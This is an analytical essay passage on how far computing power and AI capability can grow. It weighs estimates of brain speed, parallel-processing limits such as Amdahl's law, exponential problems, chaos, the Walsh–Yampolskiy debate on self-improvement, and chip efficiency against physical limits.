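Sandberg raised a related doubt in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998). The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded from this that Moravec's figure might be up to a hundred times too small. But his numbers give 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure. His second estimate was higher than Moravec's. He counted 10¹⁴ links between small columns of neurons in the cortex, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and arrived at 10¹⁰ MIPS. Reasonable methods can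 therefore give results that differ by a factor of up to ten thousand.

Moravec replied that counting signals is misleading, because the same number of switches can accomplish more or less depending on how they are connected. He wrote that the result matters, not "the fuss in doing it". But the same objection applies to counting instructions. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 at anything else.

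### What Brown's division counts

Brown used Moravec's figure to calculate how many human minds his neutron star computer could hold. He divided 10³⁰ MIPS per cubic centimetre by 10⁸ MIPS per brain and got 10²² minds per cubic centimetre. With the corrected density, the answer falls to about 10¹².

Either number counts the separate minds that might run side by side if the machine were divided up, not how many times more intelligent than a person a single mind would be. A city of a million people has a million times the computing power of one brain, but nobody would expect it to reason like a single person of enormous ability. Brown seems to have partly seen this, since he compared the time a thought would take to cross his machine with the time all of human civilisation takes to hear about and understand a new idea.

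The method gives odd results for existing machines. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can perform up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has 12 petabytes of fast memory. If one operation counts as one instruction, the data centre has the speed of 1.6 million human minds but the memory of only 120.

### Steps that cannot be shared

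To make many processors act as one faster mind, a designer has to find work they can share. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how quickly the unshared part takes over. If a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence and N processors divide the rest equally, the job runs faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose that 5 percent of the job is sequential. A thousand processors then finish it 19.6 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times as fast. Brown's 10²² minds could reach half their combined speed on one problem only if no more than about one instruction in 10²² were sequential. A mind running at Moravec's rate needs three years to carry out 10²² instructions.

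Communication between processors can limit a parallel computer's speed as much as steps that must run in sequence. Moravec told Hanson that in 1992 he tried half a dozen ways to run a robot mapping program on a machine with 4,096 small processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids of data, and the traffic between processors held it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop computer.

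Amdahl's law is less limiting when the job grows with the machine, because the law describes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, observed in 1988 that people with larger machines tackle larger problems. If the sequential part stays at 5 percent of the running time as the problem grows, a thousand processors do about 950 times as much work as one. Faster components also speed up the sequential steps, so the law limits what a supermind gains from size much more than what it gains from speed.

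### Problems that outgrow the machine

For some problems, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a planner has to make n yes-or-no choices and can find the best combination only by trying all 2ⁿ of them. Each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that tests 10¹⁵ combinations a second can handle 74 choices in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, testing one combination per operation, could handle 193 in the same time, which is only 119 more even though it is more than 10³⁵ times as fast.

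A quantum computer could search in roughly the square root of the number of steps, which would about double the number of choices it could handle at the same speed. More often, programs avoid trying every possibility by exploiting patterns in the problem or settling for a good answer. Some practical cases can therefore still be solved even though the work grows exponentially in the worst case. Because of that growth, a better method can help more than a larger planet-sized computer.

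Prediction requires precise data as well as computing power. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead with equal accuracy requires measurements about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as precise. Forecasting 40 days further ahead requires measurements about a million times as precise. In the real atmosphere, extra precision helps even less because the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists doubt that anyone could forecast daily weather in detail more than two or three weeks ahead. A supermind might avoid this limit by acting as events unfold instead of predicting them, as a pilot corrects for unforeseeable gusts.

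Experiments also take time, however fast the thinking is. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are spent waiting to see how patients fare, development would still take six years even if thought were instantaneous. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the slow step outside the computer. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments and replace some with simulations, but the accuracy of a simulation is limited by the knowledge used to build it.

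As Sandberg conceded, limits of this kind might be "more fundamental or insurmountable barriers to information processing than physics".

### Short of power or short of knowledge

Moravec believed that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because researchers each had about one MIPS of computing power throughout that period. He argued that chess programs, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved as computers got faster.

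Hanson objected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge someone had to put in, which faster computers would not necessarily help with.

In reply, Moravec said that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only conscious thought. He wrote that most human skill is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers.

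Hanson also pointed out that if computing power determines how fast AI advances, a government should, strangely, fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through this with a simple model in which human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get enough power in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers get it in year 14. But he thought ten people could not carry out enough trial and error in that time. His model therefore depends on trial and error as well as computing power, and Hanson noted that Moravec hadn't specified how many trials the work would take or what each would cost.

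Later progress supports parts of both positions. Machine learning uses computing power to acquire knowledge, which makes Hanson's distinction less clear. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) attributes the advances of that period largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which needed more processing power. But machine learning still needed a source of data, and language models learned mainly from text that people had already written.

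### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In 2016 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. But he doubted that they would then improve themselves exponentially, and gave six reasons. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), although Yampolskiy himself had made arguments similar to Walsh's two years earlier.

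Walsh, using an example from Vinge, argued that a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment. He argued that a dog's brain resembles a human one, and that with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play decently. He compared the dog to an old processor that is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if someone sped it up. That comparison works only if the processor already has the right program, and Walsh doubts that the dog has one.

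They also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh observed that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, a system can improve forever without doubling its original intelligence. Yampolskiy countered that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... He is right, but that series grows so slowly that a system improving this way might appear to have stopped, even though its intelligence would have no upper limit. The series takes about 272 million terms to reach 20 and about 10⁴³ to reach 100.

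Walsh saw no reason to think human intelligence is close to the physical maximum, and little reason to think the maximum is far above it. Yampolskiy thought the physical limits might be too distant to matter in practice. He also accepted that no amount of intelligence can solve certain mathematical problems, but a machine can be superintelligent without solving them. Some tasks also have a maximum level of performance. In checkers, for example, researchers worked out perfect play in 2007, which no mind can improve on.

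Walsh and Yampolskiy both gave most weight to Walsh's point that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. Walsh's evidence was that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning. That was true in 2016, but it described only the programs of the time. Yampolskiy answered that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. This follows by definition, but it doesn't show how much improvement remains to be found.

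### Where today's chips stand

At full speed, the Rubin data centre performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers using 10⁸ watts, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it has to erase at least eight bits. If we allow for ten erased bits, the Landauer limit at room temperature is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. The hardware therefore uses about five million times as much energy as the limit requires.

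Chips look more efficient when they calculate with shorter numbers. The same data centre uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a 4-bit one. Lockwood, who tracks such hardware, assumes that NVIDIA's highest 4-bit figure is for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule for NVIDIA's older H100 chip. The data centre does little better than that in 16-bit arithmetic, though its figure presumably includes power for cooling and networking.

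Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a five-million-fold improvement would take 46 years. Chips probably wouldn't improve that much, because erasing bits quickly and reliably takes more energy than the minimum.

Whether the brain is more efficient than the Rubin data centre depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, at 20 watts, gives 5 × 10¹² instructions per joule, slightly fewer than the data centre's 8-bit figure. Sandberg's estimate of 10¹⁶ makes the brain about 70 times as efficient as the data centre.

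Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. A top gaming graphics card now matches his estimate of the brain's raw speed, at about 10¹⁴ operations a second, but its 32 gigabytes of memory are about a three-thousandth of what he thought the brain holds.

### Thirty-three factors of ten

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how much further AI as a whole can improve. They used "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new program needs a tenth of the computing power to get the same result, effective compute has grown tenfold.

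| Source of growth | Factors of ten still available |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Better chips, present technology | about 2 |
| Better chips, near the Landauer limit | about 6 in total |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | about 9 more |

Software alone gives 13 factors of ten. Adding the best irreversible chips gives 19, using the Earth's sunlight gives 24, and using the whole Sun gives 33. Reversible computing might add more.

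The hardware figures follow from physics and are easy to check. If anything, the figure for the Sun is low. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. The Sun's output is nearly 10¹⁷ times that much power, while their two figures for chip production multiply to 10¹⁴. Collecting the Sun's full output would take a Dyson swarm.

The software figure is much less certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person learns everything in a lifetime with 10²⁴ operations, while GPT-6, which did not yet exist when they wrote, would need 10²⁹. The difference is five factors of ten if each operation is equally useful in both. They add 4 to 12 more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best possible brain. The total is 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

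A lifetime total of 10²⁴ operations is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. Estimates of the brain's speed based on Moravec's and Sandberg's methods range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Using that range would change the first step from five factors of ten to between four and eight. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also set aside regulation and other human constraints, and warn that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

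Other evidence concerns the pace of progress more than its end point. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that better algorithms make training about 1.6 times as efficient each year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed. At that rate, an improvement of 13 factors of ten would take 64 years. A forum post, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, argues that growth will stall within about a factor of ten of human knowledge because Moore's law is slowing. But slower growth does not imply a limit, and the computing power of the leading AI machines still grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year up to 2025, largely because their builders bought more chips and used more electricity.

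Effective compute is a better measure than operations per second because it includes software, but it still doesn't measure what a mind can do with those resources. A 10³³-fold increase would let a search through every combination of yes-or-no choices handle only about 110 more choices. In checkers it would add nothing. On work that divides into independent pieces, such as testing possible drugs in simulation, it might allow 10³³ times as many tests. Nobody knows which of these cases is most like the problems a supermind would want to solve.

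A distant limit therefore allows large gains but does not make them likely. In 1829 the fastest locomotive reached about 13 metres a second, about 20 million times slower than light. Passenger trains are now about seven times as fast as that locomotive, and the fastest space probe is about 15,000 times as fast. Nobody could have predicted either increase from the speed of light.
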